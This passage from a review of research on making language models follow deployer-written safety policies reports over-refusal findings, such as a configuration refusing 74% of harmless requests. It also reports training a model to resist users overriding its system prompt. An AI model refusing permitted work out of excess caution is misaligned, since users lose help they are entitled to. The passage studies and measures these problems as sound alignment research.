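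| Method | Seen rules: helpful and compliant | Seen rules: helpful but in violation | Unseen rules: helpful and compliant | Unseen rules: helpful but in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | 23.7% | 2.0% | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| Rule and five examples in the prompt | 28.6% | 1.8% | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Training on better answers only | 47.5% | 17.2% | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| Both training stages | 52.0% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 8.0% |

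When the model was only given the rule in its prompt, it seldom broke the rule but was seldom helpful. Training it to imitate the better answers made it far more helpful but far less safe, even though the training data stated the rules and varied them. The second stage, which also shows the model what not to write, removed 70% of these violations under rules seen in training and about half under unseen rules.

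The unseen rules had the same format as the training rules. Another test used 200 prompts and five detailed sets of rules written by people, including the studio's and the publisher's. Its prompts were less risky, so scores were generally higher. A human judge found that 77.0% of the trained model's answers were helpful and compliant, while 8.0% were helpful but broke the rules. For another version of Llama, with the rules and five examples in its prompt, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%. When the publisher's prompt asked for a story about opening a bar, the comparison model wrote about a character who dreamed of serving cold beer, while the trained model's character served juice, coffee and tea.

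### Policies absent from training

Much of the later evidence comes from classifiers that label whether content breaks a given policy. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained one on deliberately contradictory examples. For each of seven subjects, they wrote policies ranging from permissive to strict and labelled similar content under each policy. A post could therefore be a violation in one example and acceptable in another, so the model had to use the policy to label both correctly.

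The model has nine billion parameters and answers with a single 0 or 1, without written reasoning. On hate speech, with policies and posts it had not seen in training, it scored 91% on F1, a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. GPT-4o scored 87% and Llama-3.1-8B 73%. On harassment, the new model scored only 73%, although GPT-4o scored 30%. The unseen policies were variations on the same seven subjects, so the test doesn't show how well the model would handle a new kind of rule.

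Other classifiers reason about the policy before they answer. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the model receives several policies at once and must label the content correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from. The test is demanding because errors compound across policies. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was 86% accurate on each would succeed only 47% of the time. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than a model that reasons from the policy.

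The SingGuard team relabelled the same content under edited rules, for instance after adding an exception. When the rules changed at run time, their model was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.7% for an existing model. *BabelSafe* (2026) reports a more direct test, which left 10% of the rules out of training. Supplying the missing rule at run time improved the model's judgements, but the paper considers entirely new policy frameworks a separate challenge.

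For models that write answers, the strongest result comes from OpenAI. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini to obey the system prompt when a user tries to override it. The training rules, such as never revealing a PIN, were simple enough for a short program to check. The researchers then put written safety rules in the system prompt and tested the model on difficult conversations that no program could have graded. The training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%.

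### Stating the rule, varying it or reasoning about it

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of applying one written policy to the same models. The table shows the average share of harmful or manipulative requests that the models answered unsafely, and the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that they answered.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless requests answered | Qwen2.5-14B: unsafe | Qwen2.5-14B: harmless requests answered |
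|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.5% | 94.4% | 23.9% | 96.4% |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 7.5% | 82.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers | 8.0% | 81.6% | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 3.0% | 90.4% |

Stating the policy helped both models, especially the larger one. Training on safe answers prevented more violations but caused more needless refusals. It also lowered the smaller model's average on tests of knowledge and mathematics from 43.8% to 38.0%.

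PolicyAlign uses two copies of the model, a teacher with the policy in its prompt and a student without it. The student writes its own answers and is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. As in DAgger, the training targets cover the states the student itself reaches, and here the teacher is always available to provide them. The training minimises a KL divergence from the teacher, much like the KL penalties that keep an agent close to a demonstrator, except that here the demonstrator has the new rule in its prompt. The trained student still has one built-in policy, so a new policy requires more training.

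Zhang and colleagues' results show that training adds a lot beyond stating the rule, because every row of their table had the rule in the prompt. CoPE shows that a model can apply unfamiliar policies without written reasoning, but Chakrabarti and colleagues did not compare it with the same model trained under a single policy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of varied rules. The closest comparison is ShieldGemma, a fixed-category classifier of the same size and model family, which scored 80% on hate speech.

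Reasoning further improves compliance with safety requirements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning over Boundaries*, built SpecBench, a set of 1,500 prompts for five uses, such as children's stories and travel planning. Each use has about 20 requirements, roughly half of them about safety, and the model receives them all with the prompt. Qwen3-14B's answers met every relevant safety requirement 64.3% of the time without reasoning and 70.0% with it.

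A procedure called Align3 raised compliance to 76.4% by making the model reason first about being helpful, then about the safety requirements, and finally about all the requirements together. Making the model think for longer without these steps used about as many tokens but left compliance at 70.1%, so the improvement came from reasoning about the rules rather than from the amount of reasoning. However, one small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was slightly safer when it skipped reasoning.

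None of these experiments varied all three factors. Together they suggest that stating a rule is not enough for small models, that training on varied rules makes them much better at using a stated rule, and that reasoning can help without further training.

### Too loose for one deployer, too strict for another

Even the best methods leave many violations when the rules are strict. With Align3, Qwen3-14B broke at least one safety requirement in 24% of its SpecBench answers, and GPT-5-chat did so in 6%. Two-thirds of the prompts were unsafe requests, many of them disguised, so these rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

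Zhang and colleagues' trained model broke the rules most often on requests that were only partly acceptable. For example, a user might ask the game studio's model for a battle scene and some racist jokes. The model should write the scene and leave out the jokes. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) presents a benchmark for such cases, in which several of an organisation's policies apply to one request.

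A model can avoid violations by refusing too much. STAIR, a small model with extra safety training, met the safety requirements in 89.3% of SpecBench answers but met only 36.9% of the other requirements. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 56.9% for safety and 66.0% for the other requirements. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the training configuration with the fewest harmful answers also refused 74% of harmless requests in one test.

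Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden in their training data to prevent this. When they left these out, the model's safety score rose from 0.957 to 0.974, but its helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

The game studio's problem is harder because its model has to stop refusing things that earlier training taught it to refuse. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained a second network that adjusts a model's weights according to which safety policies the deployer has switched on. With all the policies on, a seven-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 97.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 80.0% for the original model. A version trained only by supervised fine-tuning still gave safe answers 90.9% of the time with the relevant policy off, which made it stricter than the original model. They found that caution persisted most on subjects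 such as violence, where the original model already refused without reasoning about a policy.

### Where the comparison with control problems breaks down

A written rule in the prompt plays the same role as the cost limit that some control policies take as an input. In both cases, the training data must show how the right behaviour changes with the input. A refusal, like the van waiting at the depot, breaks no rule but doesn't do the job. Filters have the same weakness as safety layers. When Zhang and colleagues let their trained model replace its own unsafe answers with refusals, violations of unseen rules fell from 8.0% to 4.0%, but helpful, compliant answers also fell, from 42.8% to 36.6%. *DynaGuard* (2025) describes a filter that instead explains the violation so that the model can rewrite its answer.

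A driver's records contain nothing about roads the driver never used, but a language model has the advantage of learning from a huge amount of other text before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this advantage by fine-tuning GPT-4o to stop refusing. Under seen rules, the share of its answers that were helpful and followed the rules rose from 32.8% to 51.9%, so it already had abilities that it was not using when it refused. But the share that were helpful and broke the rules also rose, from 0.8% to 24.1%, because removing the refusals did not teach the model what the new rules prohibited.

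Language models also rarely have a numerical cost limit. *Reasoning over Boundaries* starts with one: the model should meet as many behavioural requirements as possible while its expected safety risk stays within a budget ε. This is the form of a constrained Markov decision process. For the benchmark, the researchers set ε to zero, but because models can rarely achieve that, they use a score instead. An unsafe answer scores 0 and a safe one scores

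0.3 + 0.7r

where r is the share of behavioural requirements it meets. This score allows a trade-off that a strict limit would forbid. A model that breaks a safety rule in 10% of answers and is otherwise perfect scores 0.90, while one that never breaks a rule but always meets 80% of the behavioural requirements scores 0.86.

The cost function is also less reliable, because another model usually classifies answers as violations. SpecBench was built partly with GPT-4.1, which also judged the answers and was one of the models tested, although other judges gave similar results. Suppose a judge misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers. A model with a true violation rate of 5% would then appear to have a rate of 6.4%. A model with no violations would appear to have a rate of 2%, so these judgements could not confirm that a model meets a limit of zero.

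Guo and colleagues avoided this problem in training by using only rules that a program can check, which excludes most safety policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues kept ordinary written policies but revised each one until a labelling program gave nearly the same labels under two differently worded versions. People had to settle the remaining disagreements.
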